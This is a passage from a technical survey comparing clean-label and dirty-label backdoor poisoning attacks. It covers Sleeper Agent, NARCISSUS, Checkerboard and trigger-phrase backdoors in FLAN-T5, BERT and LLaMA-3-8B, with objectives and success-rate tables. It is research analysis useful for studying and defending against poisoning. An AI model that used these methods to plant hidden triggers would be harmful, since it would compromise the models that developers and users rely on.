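where f gives the activations of the layer just before the last one. The constraint keeps every pixel of z within 16/255 of the dog photograph, so z looks like a dog. To the last layer, however, it looks like a truck with a patch. The attacker makes many such images together, using fresh truck photographs and patch positions at every step so that the trigger also works on trucks it has not seen.

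Saha and colleagues tested this on pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and ran BadNets with false labels for comparison. They report how often the model still recognised patched source images. With only two classes, every failure is a success for the attacker, so the success rate is 100% minus that accuracy:

| Poisoned images | BadNets, false labels | Hidden trigger, correct labels |
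|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44.5% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 57.6% | 56.3% |
| 200 | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| 400 | 77.7% | 78.6% |

These are averages over ten class pairs. Results varied by about 15 points between pairs, so the small differences between the columns mean little. The budget ratio in this experiment is close to 1.

The frozen layers probably explain why. The last layer is the only part of the network that learns, and its input, f(z), is close to what a patched truck would produce. A person sees a correctly labelled dog, but the last layer is trained on a truck's features labelled "dog", which is nearly the same evidence a BadNets poison provides. If so, the attack should weaken when more of the network can change. It did in a version that matched an earlier layer, where success was about 50% when the victim retrained only the last layer and 35% when the victim retrained the last three.

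Adding classes also made the attack harder. With 400 poisoned images and one source class, the success rate was 79% with two classes, 69.3% with 20 and 36.0% with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. On the 1,000-class model, success rose to 49.2% with 600 images, 59.2% with 800 and 63.4% with 1,000. On the 20-class model, 400 images gave a success rate of only 30.7% when images from any other class had to be classified as the target.

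### Imitating the gradient of a false label

Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, set out to hide the trigger from a victim who trains the whole network from scratch. The attacker then has no frozen features to aim at and must anticipate what training will do with the poison. As an optimization problem, this has two levels:

minimise over δ: the average of L(F(x + p; θ(δ)), y_t) over source-class images x,

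where θ(δ) minimises Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) over θ.

In the lower line, the victim trains a network F in the ordinary way on images xᵢ with small alterations δᵢ and correct labels yᵢ. The resulting weights θ(δ) depend on the alterations. In the upper line, the attacker chooses the alterations so that the trained network classifies source images with the patch p as the target class y_t. At most M of the alterations can be nonzero, and none may change a pixel by more than 16/255.

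Solving this exactly would mean working out how every pixel change affects training, which is impractical for a deep network. Souri and colleagues instead adapted a shortcut from *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020), a clean-label attack that makes a model misclassify one particular test image without any trigger. An attacker free to use false labels would simply add that test image to the training data with the wrong label. *Witches' Brew* alters correctly labelled images so that they push the network's weights in the same direction as the mislabelled test image would.

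For a backdoor, the direction to imitate is the average gradient of the loss on patched source images labelled as the target class. Call it g_adv, and call the average gradient on the M poisoned images g_train. The attacker minimises

1 − (g_train · g_adv) / (‖g_train‖ ‖g_adv‖),

which is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. A small enough training step against g_train then also lowers the attacker's loss, provided that the gradients stay aligned as the weights change. The formula ignores the lengths of the gradients because these vary greatly during training.

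BadNets adds patched source images with the target label to the training set, so Sleeper Agent is a clean-label imitation of a dirty-label attack. The imitation can only be approximate, because the attacker can change pixels only within a limited range and computes the changes on a surrogate model instead of the victim's.

Souri and colleagues made two additions to gradient matching. They poison the target-class images with the largest gradients on the surrogate, which tend to be images the model finds difficult (the previous section explains why they choose these). They also retrain the surrogate on the poisoned data four times while computing the alterations, because a surrogate trained only on clean data is a poor approximation of a victim trained on poisoned data. With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, gradient matching without either addition reached 33.95% success. Retraining alone raised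 this to 59.42%, choosing the images alone raised it to 63.49%, and the two together raised it to 85.27%.

The complete attack has the most detailed published budget curve of the clean-label attacks described here:

| Poisoned CIFAR-10 images | Share of the training set | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 24.71% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 49.76% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 72.48% |
| 400 | 0.8% | 81.44% |
| 500 | 1% | 85.27% |

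Souri and colleagues list the fourth share as 0.6%, but 400 out of 50,000 is 0.8%. Doubling the budget from 50 to 100 poisoned examples doubles the success rate, while doubling it from 250 to 500 adds only 13 points. The margins of error are about four to six points, so the gains between the largest budgets are uncertain.

All these figures are for a source-specific attack, in which Souri and colleagues draw the source and target classes at random. Saha and colleagues tested a different attack, but the fall from 69% to 31% in their 20-class test suggests how much harder it can be to cover every source.

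Success also varied widely between pairs of classes. With 500 images, it averaged 85% but was above 95% in most trials, so a minority of pairs must have done much worse. Souri and colleagues suggest that some classes are harder to attack because they contain large objects that dominate the picture even with the patch on it.

The curve is for an attacker who knows the victim's architecture. When Souri and colleagues computed the alterations on one kind of network and trained the victim on another, poisoning 500 images gave a success rate of only about 30%. Using several kinds of network as surrogates, none of them the victim's, raised the average to 54%.

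On ImageNet, Sleeper Agent reached a 44% success rate at a global poison rate of 0.05%, and 27.33% at half that rate. Souri and colleagues equate 0.05% with 500 images, but 500 is closer to 0.04% of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images. The global rate is small because it is measured across all 1,000 classes. An average class has about 1,280 images, so the attacker had to alter roughly two-fifths of the target class to reach 44%.

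### Dividing a count from one paper by a count from another

It is tempting to turn these results into a budget ratio. Sleeper Agent needs 500 images for 85% success, so one could divide 500 by the number of images in some dirty-label attack that does about as well or better. The answer depends almost entirely on which one:

| Dirty-label attack | Poisoned images | 500 divided by that count |
|---|---|---|
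| Random pattern, pretrained face network | 11 | 45 |
| Purple sunglasses, face network trained from scratch | 57 | 8.8 |
| BadNets patch, CIFAR-10 | about 75 | 6.7 |
| Black-framed glasses, face network trained from scratch | 577 | 0.9 |

The last row would mean that correct labels need slightly fewer poisoned examples than false ones. Only the row for the BadNets patch uses the same dataset as Sleeper Agent, and the two attacks still differ. The BadNets patch covers 3 × 3 pixels and Sleeper Agent's covers 8 × 8, about seven times the area. BadNets also has to work on nine source classes, while Sleeper Agent has to work on only one. Both differences favour Sleeper Agent, but it has to keep its patch out of the training data, which BadNets doesn't. The two papers don't show how far these differences cancel out, so the 6.7 could be well above or well below the true effect of correct labels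 on the number of poisoned examples needed.

Budget curves are much more useful for comparing versions of the same attack. Gradient matching without image selection and retraining reached 34% success with 500 poisoned images, whereas Sleeper Agent, which includes both, reached 50% with 100. Both tests used the same dataset, patch, perturbation bound and measure of success, so the two additions cut the budget needed for 34% success to less than a fifth.

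## The same trigger with and without false labels

One team can avoid most of the differences that distort a ratio of poison counts from two papers by running both attacks with the same dataset, target class, network, training recipe, trigger and number of poisoned images. The team adds the trigger to images of trucks, cats and ships labeled "bird" in the dirty-label run, and to correctly labeled images of birds in the clean-label run. The poisoned images in the two runs then differ only in the underlying picture.

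This comparison isolates the value of controlling labels better than any other design, but it measures the two advantages of false labels together: they push the model harder to learn the trigger, and they put trucks with the trigger in the training data.

### Images

Zeng and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and "bird" as the target class. The success rates are averages over three runs.

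| Trigger | Poisoned images | False labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 25 | 88.12% | 2.60% |
| Blended picture | 25 | 77.99% | 1.40% |
| Smooth pattern | 400 | 90.13% | 12.71% |

The pattern is smooth, which helps it evade detectors that look for high-frequency noise. The poisoning budget is 0.8% of the training set, or 8% of the target class. Poisoning 25 correctly labelled images raised the attack success rate only one or two percentage points above the 0.44% measured on a model with no backdoor.

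Each row compares success rates at a single budget, so no row gives a budget ratio. For example, the results for the smooth pattern prove only that R(90%) is above 1.

For the BadNets patch, Zeng and colleagues also increased the number of poisoned birds until the clean-label attack worked. It passed 90% when about 70% of the class had the patch, which is 3,500 images. The dirty-label attack came close to 90% with 25, so

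R ≈ 3,500 / 25 = 140.

This figure is rough because the dirty-label attack stopped just short of 90%, and the last few percentage points can take many more poisoned images. If it needed 50 images to pass 90%, R would be 70. But it may need fewer than 25 images to reach 88%, which would make R at that level higher. The clean-label threshold is also approximate, since it comes from a curve with few points. Even so, the ratio is close to the maximum measurable on CIFAR-10, because with 5,000 images per class and 25 dirty-label poisons, R cannot exceed 200 unless the clean-label attack fails altogether.

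Putting the patch on 3,500 bird images also lowered accuracy on clean birds from 94% to about 85%, which R does not take into account. Every other class stayed above 89%. Accuracy on birds probably fell because only 1,500 training birds had no patch, and the model could classify the other 3,500 by the patch alone. A victim who checks accuracy class by class would notice the drop. With 25 mislabelled images, accuracy on birds was 93.6%, the same as for the clean model.

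It is less clear how many poisoned images it takes for this damage to begin. With 400 smooth-pattern poisons, accuracy on birds was 91.3% with correct labels and 93.5% with false ones. But accuracy also fell to about 92% in the clean-label runs with only 25 poisoned images, too few to do much harm, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

The same comparison says little on the two larger-image datasets in the paper:

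| Dataset | Poisoned images | Trigger | False labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (83 people's faces) | 3 | BadNets patch | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PubFig | 3 | Blended picture | 30.17% | 1.55% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 50 | BadNets patch | 0.39% | 0.23% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50 | Blended picture | 0.47% | 0.52% |

Both attacks fail in three of the four rows, which shows only that 50 images are too few for either attack on Tiny ImageNet. When both success rates are near 0% or both are near 100%, the comparison can't show whether labels matter.

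In *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains*, Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) tested the claim that clean-label attacks need far more poisoned examples than dirty-label ones, because they thought it rested on a single CIFAR-10 experiment. For images, their trigger was a square of random pixels in three sizes. They poisoned 25, 300, 575 or 850 of 50,000 training images. With false labels, 300 poisoned images were enough for 100% success on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothes.

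With correct labels, the attack was much more effective on CIFAR-10 than on Fashion-MNIST, especially with the largest square, which measures 12 × 12 pixels. On Fashion-MNIST it remained weak even with 850 images and barely improved beyond 300. The largest square covers 14% of a CIFAR-10 image and 18% of a Fashion-MNIST image, so its relative size doesn't explain the difference.

Koffas and colleagues suggest that a colour trigger contains more information than a grey one, and that networks learn the features of clothes very easily. The second explanation fits the argument about competing features. Their networks classified about 94% of the clothes correctly, compared with 85% or 90% of the CIFAR-10 images, so a model trained on correctly labelled garments is less likely to rely on the trigger.

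### Tables of numbers

Tabular data consist of records with a fixed set of columns, such as loan applications. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* describes an attack that sets one column to a value above its real maximum by a tenth of the column's range. The researchers used a single column when they compared attacks with and without false labels, because adding columns would have made it hard to separate the effect of the labels from the effect of a larger trigger.

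The dataset with 37 dirty-label and 121 clean-label examples is CovType, which describes patches of forest in seven classes. The victim model was TabNet, a neural network for tabular data. The clean-label attack used about 3.3 times as many poisoned records as the dirty-label attack. The paper gives the two budgets as rates of 0.01% and nearly 2%, a ratio of about 200, but these rates have different denominators. The first is a share of the whole training set, which has about 370,000 records, and the second is a share of the target class, which has 6,075.

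The paper also covers two datasets with two classes each, HIGGS (particle collisions) and LOAN (loans). On both, the clean-label attack used twice the poison rate of the dirty-label attack and reached about the same success. If the clean-label rate is again a share of the target class, and that class contains about half the data, both attacks poisoned about the same number of records and R is about 1. If both rates are shares of the whole training set, R is about 2.

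The gap was wider for other models. With SAINT, another neural network for tabular data, the clean-label attack never worked well on the datasets with more than two classes. With XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, the clean-label attack's success on CovType rose very slowly as the poisoning rate increased, although most other attacks in the study reached 100% success at very low rates. The ratio of 3 therefore applies to one model on one dataset.

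### Text and speech

In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) tested both kinds of labelling on FLAN-T5, a language model they fine-tuned to classify reviews as positive or negative. The attacker wants negative reviews to pass as positive. In the clean-label attack on SST2, a set of short film reviews, they added "tell me seriously" to the end of 181 positive reviews, or 5% of that class. The model then classified 99.23% of negative reviews containing that phrase as positive, up from about 10% without poisoning.

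The dirty-label attack on SST2 added a trigger phrase to 0.5% of the negative reviews, about 17, and relabelled them as positive. Its success rate was again very high. The clean-label attack poisoned 181 reviews, about 11 times as many.

They also trained the model on Yelp and IMDB reviews, with "Give your honest opinion." as the trigger. The success rate was practically 100% both when they poisoned 5% of the positive class with correct labels and when they poisoned 0.2% of the negative class with false labels. The two classes are the same size, so the attack with correct labels used 25 times as many poisoned examples.

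These ratios compare budgets that worked, which may be larger than the minimum needed. On SST2, the clean-label figure is probably close to the minimum, because one-word triggers needed 4% or 5% of the class for moderate to high success. The dirty-label minimum may be well below 17, which would put R above 11. The choice of trigger word also affects the success rate. At 5% of the class, "Seriously" reached 94%, "Xylophone" 85% and "Honestly" 71%.

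In the experiments by Koffas and colleagues, which used a few unusual words as the trigger, the clean-label attack needed more poison on AG News than on IMDB. AG News consists of short news items on four topics, and many of the words in an item reveal its topic. An IMDB film review is longer but usually contains only a few words that express an opinion, so the model has fewer words besides the trigger from which to learn the label.

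Results from 2025 complicate this explanation. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* takes four triggers designed for false labels and uses them with correct ones, at a global poison rate of 2%. With randomly chosen examples, the success rates on BERT, a standard language model, were:

| Trigger | IMDB (long reviews) | SST2 (short reviews) |
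|---|---|---|
| Nonsense word | 6.5% | 93.1% |
| Inserted sentence | 10.0% | 76.3% |
| Fixed sentence structure | 40.7% | 36.3% |
| Biblical style | 81.7% | 28.0% |

In this study, IMDB is harder than SST2 to attack with a clean-label single-word trigger, but easier with a style trigger that changes the whole text. IMDB reviews average 234 words and SST2 reviews average 19, so one added word may have less effect in an IMDB review. Across 48 combinations of model, dataset and trigger, the average success rate was 42% when the attacker poisoned random examples and 68% when the attacker chose those that looked least like the target class. The study didn't test dirty-label attacks, so its results can't be used to calculate the ratio of poisoned examples the two kinds of attack need.

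*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares false and correct labels for ten attacks on text classifiers. Most of the attacks already worked very well with false labels. With correct labels, most were weaker, and adding a term to the training loss raised their success considerably, especially at poison rates of 1% to 5%. Only an attacker who controls training can add this term, so someone who can only supply text is left with the weaker clean-label attack.

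For speech, Koffas and colleagues added a high-pitched tone lasting 20 to 80 milliseconds to recordings of single spoken words. On a ten-word dataset, the attack almost always succeeded on one of their two networks with 100 mislabelled recordings, while 200 correctly labelled ones had little effect. On a 30-word version, even 547 correctly labelled recordings were too few, although longer tones helped slightly. These results show that R is above 2, perhaps well above, but the experiments used too few correctly labelled recordings to measure it.

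*Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (2024), which studies systems that interpret spoken commands, says a clean-label attack needs an adversarial change to the recording to work. That may be good advice for speech, but it isn't true in general, because the text and tabular attacks above reached high success rates with a plain trigger and correct labels.

### Graphs

A graph is a set of items, called nodes, and the links between them. In node classification, a model assigns each node to a category, such as the topic of a scientific paper based on its words and citations. Koffas and colleagues used false labels in all their graph experiments, but Xing, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared attacks with and without false labels using the same trigger in *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task*.

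The trigger consists of the largest feature values of the best-connected node in the target class, copied into the poisoned nodes. The table gives success rates on GraphSAGE, a standard graph network, at a poison rate of 4%, averaged over all target classes.

| Dataset | False labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cora (papers) | 95.8% | 80.4% |
| CiteSeer (papers) | 99.5% | 98.1% |
| PubMed (papers) | 82.2% | 76.0% |
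| Flickr (images) | 99.5% | 98.8% |

The effect of false labels varies widely between classes, which the averages don't show. For one class in Cora, the success rate was 98.5% with false labels and 47.6% with correct ones. For another, the rates were 96.8% and 95.0%. The first class also had the largest gap on both of the other networks tested, so its large gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Either attack might have succeeded with fewer nodes on CiteSeer and Flickr, so the close results there don't mean that R is close to 1. The budgets were also large for the clean-label attack. Cora has 140 training nodes, 20 in each class. The 4% is presumably a share of all 140, because 4% of one class would be less than one node. That makes five or six poisoned nodes, at least a quarter of the target class. In Flickr, 4% of the training set would be 1,785 nodes, and the smallest class has 1,742.

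### Why the ratio ranges from about 1 to over 100

The experiments that allow at least a rough estimate of R give very different answers:

| Data and trigger | Budget with false labels | Budget with correct labels | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets patch | 25 images | about 3,500 images | about 140 |
| Yelp and IMDB, phrase | 0.2% of a class | 5% of a class | about 25 |
| SST2, phrase | about 17 reviews | 181 reviews | about 11 |
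| CovType, one column (TabNet) | 37 records | 121 records | about 3 |
| HIGGS and LOAN, one column | not given as a count | twice the false-label rate | about 1 to 2 |

Part of the explanation is how well the natural features predict the label. Without any attack, TabNet was right on 66% of LOAN records and 77% of HIGGS records. Suppose that a model for a two-class problem is always 66% confident in its answer and is right 66% of the time. A correctly labelled example then pulls on the trigger's weight with an average strength of

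0.66 × 0.34 + 0.34 × 0.66 ≈ 0.45,

and a mislabelled one with an average strength of

0.66 × 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.34 ≈ 0.55.

The mislabelled example has an advantage of only about 1.2 to 1. If the model is 95% confident and right 95% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.095 for the correctly labelled example and 0.905 for the mislabelled one, an advantage of 9.5 to 1. These ratios compare pulls at one moment in training, not the number of poisoned examples each attack needs, but they show why false labels help the attacker little on a task the model can hardly do.

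Accuracy can't be the whole explanation. TabNet was right on 94% of CovType records and the CIFAR-10 models on about 95% of images, yet the ratio is about 3 for CovType and about 140 for CIFAR-10. The triggers are also very different. The CovType trigger is a value that occurs in no real record, and it enters the network directly as one of 54 inputs. Wang and colleagues' theory predicts that such a trigger is easy to learn, because the clean data do not vary in that region. The BadNets patch is a few pixels in a photograph, and the photographs were randomly shifted and flipped during training. Koffas and colleagues found that larger triggers usually raised attack success on images, text and sound.

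The ratio of 140 is for about 90% success, where a clean-label curve may have flattened. The ratio at 50% could be quite different, but the published CIFAR-10 numbers for the dirty-label attack cover only 25 images, so we can't calculate it from them.

Chance adds to the spread because most of these experiments choose which examples to poison at random. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in the language model LLaMA-3-8B. Across three settings, with the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed, success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which poisoned examples they used. If image and tabular attacks are even half as sensitive, a ratio based on a few random draws could be off by a large factor. Averaging over three or five runs, as the CIFAR-10 and CovType studies do, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

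### Whose trigger to hold fixed

Most of these experiments test how well a trigger designed for false labels works without them. This is the right way to measure the value of false labels for that trigger, but it doesn't predict well what a clean-label attacker can do, because the attacker can use a different trigger.

Let m_dirty(T) and m_clean(T) be the smallest budgets that reach a given success rate with trigger T. The same-trigger experiments measure

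m_clean(T) / m_dirty(T)

for a single T. A comparison of the best attack of each kind would instead measure

(smallest m_clean(T) over all T) / (smallest m_dirty(T) over all T).

The ratio of clean-label to dirty-label images for a single trigger can differ greatly from the ratio when each attacker picks the trigger that needs the fewest images. Suppose one trigger needs 25 mislabelled images or 3,500 correctly labelled ones, and another needs 50 of either. The same-trigger ratio is 140 for the first and 1 for the second. If these are the only two triggers, the dirty-label attacker uses the first with 25 images, the clean-label attacker uses the second with 50, and the ratio between them is 2.

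A clean-label attacker would change the trigger used for the BadNets result on CIFAR-10. Training used random flips and crops, and Turner, Tsipras and Mądry had already found that copying the patch into all four corners works better under those conditions. The graph experiments have the opposite bias, because Xing and colleagues built their trigger from features of the target class so that it would work with correct labels, then gave the same trigger to the dirty-label attacker. The small gaps on CiteSeer and Flickr may partly reflect that choice.

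The test with 400 images also shows directly that a different trigger can make up for the lack of false labels. The smooth pattern scored 12.71% with correct labels and 90.13% with false ones, while a version of the *NARCISSUS* trigger under the same restriction on fine detail scored 90.30% with correct labels.

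## Attacks that see only the target class and choose their own trigger

Most of the clean-label attacks described so far rely on data from other classes. Sleeper Agent computes its alterations on a surrogate trained on the whole dataset, and the label-consistent attack needs a classifier that can tell birds from everything else. Someone who uploads photographs of their own face to a shared collection doesn't have the data to train either model. Zeng and colleagues designed *NARCISSUS* for an attacker who has only target-class data, and in their tests it did better than the same number of mislabelled BadNets images. Four years later, *Checkerboard* reached a similar success rate with a fixed pattern that the attacker can write down before seeing any images. These two attacks are the best evidence that a clean-label attacker no longer needs more poisoned examples than a dirty-label attacker.

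### A pattern that makes birds more bird-like

The *NARCISSUS* attacker has pictures of the target class, here birds, and knows roughly what the victim's model is for, so they can collect outside pictures of the same general kind. Zeng and colleagues took these from Tiny ImageNet for the attack on CIFAR-10, and from CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrity faces, for the attack on PubFig. The outside pictures shared no classes with the victim's data.

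The attacker trains a surrogate model on the outside pictures and then fine-tunes it on the birds. Next, the attacker searches for a single pattern, δ, that makes the surrogate as confident as possible that every bird is a bird:

δ* = argmin over δ of Σ L(f_sur(x + δ), t), subject to ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ 16/255.

The sum runs over the target-class images x, t is the target class, f_sur is the surrogate and L is the cross-entropy loss. The attacker starts from a blank pattern and takes 1,000 gradient steps, and after each step clips any value that exceeds the bound. The attacker then adds the finished pattern to a few randomly chosen bird images without changing their labels.

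The objective contains no trucks or ships because it looks for features that count as evidence for "bird" in any picture, rather than trying to push images across a boundary between classes. Zeng and colleagues reason that the direction towards "bird" depends mainly on where the bird images lie and much less on the victim model's class boundaries. Other classes still matter indirectly, since a surrogate can only favour "bird" over some alternative, which the outside pictures supply.

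The success rate depends on how much the surrogate is fine-tuned. With 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, it was 85.88% if the surrogate never trained on birds, 97.36% after five passes through them and 83.80% after fifteen. Zeng and colleagues suggest that an over-tuned surrogate already has a loss near zero on the birds, which leaves the search little to improve. The attacker doesn't have to guess the victim's architecture. Across nine pairings of three networks as surrogate and victim, the success rate stayed between 82% and 100%.

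The table sets the attack beside the dirty-label runs from the previous section, which used the same number of images:

| Dataset | Poisoned images | *NARCISSUS*, correct labels | BadNets, false labels | Blended, false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 97.36% | 88.12% | 77.99% |
| PubFig | 3 | 99.89% | 0.00% | 30.17% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50 | 85.81% | 0.39% | 0.47% |

All three attacks are all-to-one. Fifty images are 10% of a Tiny ImageNet class, and three are about 2% of an average PubFig class. The clean-label attack wins every row, although its attacker sees one class and can't touch a label. (*NARCISSUS* also strengthens its trigger at test time, and other researchers have reported far lower scores for it under other conditions.)

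Zeng and colleagues attribute the PubFig result to the data. Faces vary less than general photographs, so it is easier to find a pattern that indicates one person and conflicts with little else. The images are also larger, which leaves more room for the pattern.

### A pattern worked out without data

*Checkerboard* replaces the search with a formula. A photograph x is represented as a list of pixel values, and the covariance matrix Σ records how those values vary together across natural images. The pattern αδ has shape δ and strength α. Adding it to every photograph shifts the average image but leaves Σ unchanged.

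The Fisher discriminant ratio measures how well a direction w separates the clean photographs from the shifted ones. It is the squared gap between the two averages along w, divided by the sum of the two variances. For the best w, it equals

max over w of (α wᵀδ)² / (2 wᵀΣw) = (α²/2) δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

The right-hand side is large when δ points in a direction along which photographs hardly vary. Wang and colleagues, and later Flynn and colleagues, derived much the same advice for attackers who use false labels.

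An attacker without data doesn't know Σ, so the paper substitutes a general fact about photographs: neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. It considers only grey patterns, with one value g between −1 and 1 for each pixel, and replaces δᵀΣ⁻¹δ with

λ Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β Σ gᵢ².

The first sum runs over pairs of horizontally or vertically adjacent pixels, the second runs over all pixels, and λ and β are positive. A pattern that changes abruptly between neighbours gets a high score, while a smooth one gets a low score because photographs are full of smooth variation.

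No pair can add more than (1 − (−1))² = 4 to the first sum, and no pixel can add more than 1 to the second. The alternating pattern

g(u, v) = (−1)^(u+v),

where u and v are the row and column, reaches both limits everywhere, because every square on a chessboard differs from the squares that share a side with it. It is therefore the best pattern whatever the values of λ and β, and only its negative does equally well.

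The answer does depend on which pixels count as neighbours. On a chessboard, diagonal neighbours match. If the score also includes diagonal pairs and gives them more than about half the weight of the others, stripes beat the chessboard. The formula also says nothing about whether a network will learn the pattern. The paper therefore trained models on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images and compared eight patterns at the same strength, 10/255:

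| Pattern | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random colour noise | 0.64% |
| Random black-and-white noise | 4.15% |
| Fisher pattern from the real data, any colours | 10.23% |
| Chessboard with 2 × 2 squares | 33.93% |
| Horizontal stripes | 58.44% |
| Vertical stripes | 84.01% |
| Fisher pattern from the real data, grey only | 93.48% |
| Chessboard with single-pixel squares | 95.72% |

The two patterns computed from real data show that the Fisher ratio doesn't predict success by itself. Every grey pattern is also a permitted colour pattern, so the best colour pattern has at least as high a ratio as the best grey one. The search isn't guaranteed to find either, but the drop from 93% success with grey to 10% with colour suggests that restricting the pattern to grey helps the attack a great deal. Horizontal and vertical stripes are also equal in the theory for square images, but their success rates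 differ by 26 percentage points.

For the question of how many poisoned examples an attack needs, the range of success rates in this table matters more than the derivation. Success rates run from under 1% to over 95%, even though the labels, the number of poisoned images and the strength of the trigger are the same in every row.

### How few images the chessboard needs

The main results are averages over five runs with a ResNet-18 victim model. The attack is all-to-one, and the trigger is no stronger at test time than in training. CelebA-8 sorts faces into eight classes by make-up, smile and open mouth, and IN-100 contains 100 ImageNet classes.

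| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of the target class | Success with poison | Success without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.4% | 95.72% | 5.20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 10% | 96.39% | 0.07% |
| CelebA-8 | 20 | 0.04% | 100% | 0.01% |
| IN-100 | 520 | 40% | 83.76% | 0.01% |

The last column shows how a model trained on clean data responds to the same trigger. By that comparison, the poison accounts for nearly all of the success. The attack also worked for every choice of target class, with success rates from 90% to 97% across the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

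On IN-100, the attacker has to alter 520 images, which is only 0.4% of the training set but two-fifths of the target class. Success drops quickly with fewer images, to 59.23% at 460. The trigger is also stronger here, at 16/255 instead of 10/255.

Transformers, which usually need more training data than the other networks in these tests, were harder to attack when trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. With 20 poisoned images, the attack success rate was 50.23% on CCT, a compact transformer, and 35.77% on ViT-Small. With 100, the rates were 76.06% and 53.58%. The same transformers were also worse at the ordinary task, with accuracies of 88% and 84%, and the paper suggests that 50,000 small images are too few for them to learn either the classes or the trigger well. A transformer pretrained on ImageNet was about as vulnerable as the other networks when the victim fine-tuned it on IN-100, with an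 attack success rate of 79.21%.

JPEG compression easily destroys a pattern this fine. In tests of defences on CIFAR-10, compression at quality 85 cut the success rate from 95.72% to 0.64%, and even mild compression at quality 95 cut it to 44.77%. A coarser chessboard with 2 × 2 squares still had a 47.54% success rate at quality 85, but it used 100 poisoned images instead of 20. Twenty poisoned images are therefore enough only if the victim leaves fine detail intact.

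The most striking number in the paper is for a single poisoned image. With one altered picture among 50,000, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was 74.41%. This puts a limit on the budget ratio even though the paper ran no dirty-label attack. A dirty-label attacker also needs at least one image, so at any success rate up to 74%,

R = 1 / m_dirty ≤ 1.

For this trigger, network and dataset, false labels can't reduce the number of images needed to reach 74%. They might still raise the success rate that one image achieves.

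The limit exists because an attack must poison at least one whole image, and it would disappear if the task were harder. At a strength of 4/255 instead of 10/255, 20 images gave a success rate of only 37.47%, which leaves room for false labels to help. There is even more room on IN-100. The published experiments are consistent with a mislabelled chessboard reaching 83.76% there with 52 images, which would make R 10, or with 520, which would make R 1.

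### What the dirty-label attacks were missing

The *NARCISSUS* comparison changes two things at once. The dirty-label attacks have false labels and simple triggers, while *NARCISSUS* has correct labels and an optimized one. Arranging the CIFAR-10 results with 25 images by trigger and label makes the problem plain:

| Trigger | False labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 88.12% | 2.60% |
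| *NARCISSUS* pattern | not tested | 97.36% |

The right-hand column shows that a better trigger raises a clean-label attack's success rate by almost 95 points. The top row repeats the previous section's same-trigger comparison, in which false labels raise the success rate by about 85 points. Because one cell is empty, the table does not show whether false labels would help an attacker who uses the *NARCISSUS* pattern.

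With 25 images, that cell might not be very informative anyway, because it can exceed 97.36% by at most 2.64 points. A useful test would reduce the number of images until the clean-label version fails about half the time, then add false labels.

An attacker who can change labels can also leave them as they are, and so could copy *NARCISSUS* exactly and get the same result. The ability to change labels therefore can't increase the number of images the best attack needs. When a clean-label attack beats a dirty-label one, the dirty-label attacker was using a worse trigger or a worse way of placing it, so the comparison isn't evidence that correct labels help the attacker. Clean-label attacks now match BadNets because triggers have improved since 2017. Showing that label control no longer helps would require a different experiment, in which both attackers use the best available trigger.

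*Hide in Plain Sight* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported another clean-label win of this kind. The "attacker" wants to find out whether a company has trained a model on their photographs without permission, so they hide a trigger in the photographs before publishing them, then check whether the company's model responds to it. The method resembles *NARCISSUS*, but it is source-specific and uses data from the whole dataset. For example, it computes a pattern that makes a surrogate model classify cats as birds, then adds that pattern to correctly labelled birds.

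Chen and colleagues poisoned 25 of 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and ran BadNets with false labels for comparison. They did the same on CIFAR-100, and on Tiny ImageNet with 50 of 50,000 images. The table gives the results for both CIFAR datasets.

| Victim | CIFAR-10, optimized trigger, correct labels | CIFAR-10, BadNets, false labels | CIFAR-100, optimized trigger, correct labels | CIFAR-100, BadNets, false labels |
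|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 60.79% | 55.54% | 69.67% | 2.11% |
| VGG16 | 82.29% | 7.28% | 75.25% | 3.14% |
| MobileNetV2 | 55.36% | 4.62% | 64.24% | 1.02% |

The optimized trigger also beat BadNets on all three networks on Tiny ImageNet. Chen and colleagues suggest that with so little poison, a model in a dirty-label attack can't learn the link between trigger and label well. That can't be true of false labels in general, because Zeng and colleagues reached 88.12% success with 25 mislabelled, patched images in a training set twice as large. The fixed patch was a weak baseline in most of these tests, and only fixed, visible triggers were tested with false labels.

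Dao, Doan and Wong report in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* that their clean-label attack, which uses real objects such as sunglasses and tennis balls as triggers, can surpass dirty-label attacks in hard settings, where the backdoor has to work even as the object's size, position and lighting vary. The attacker needs the training data and photographs of the source class with the object, which is far more than access to the target class alone.

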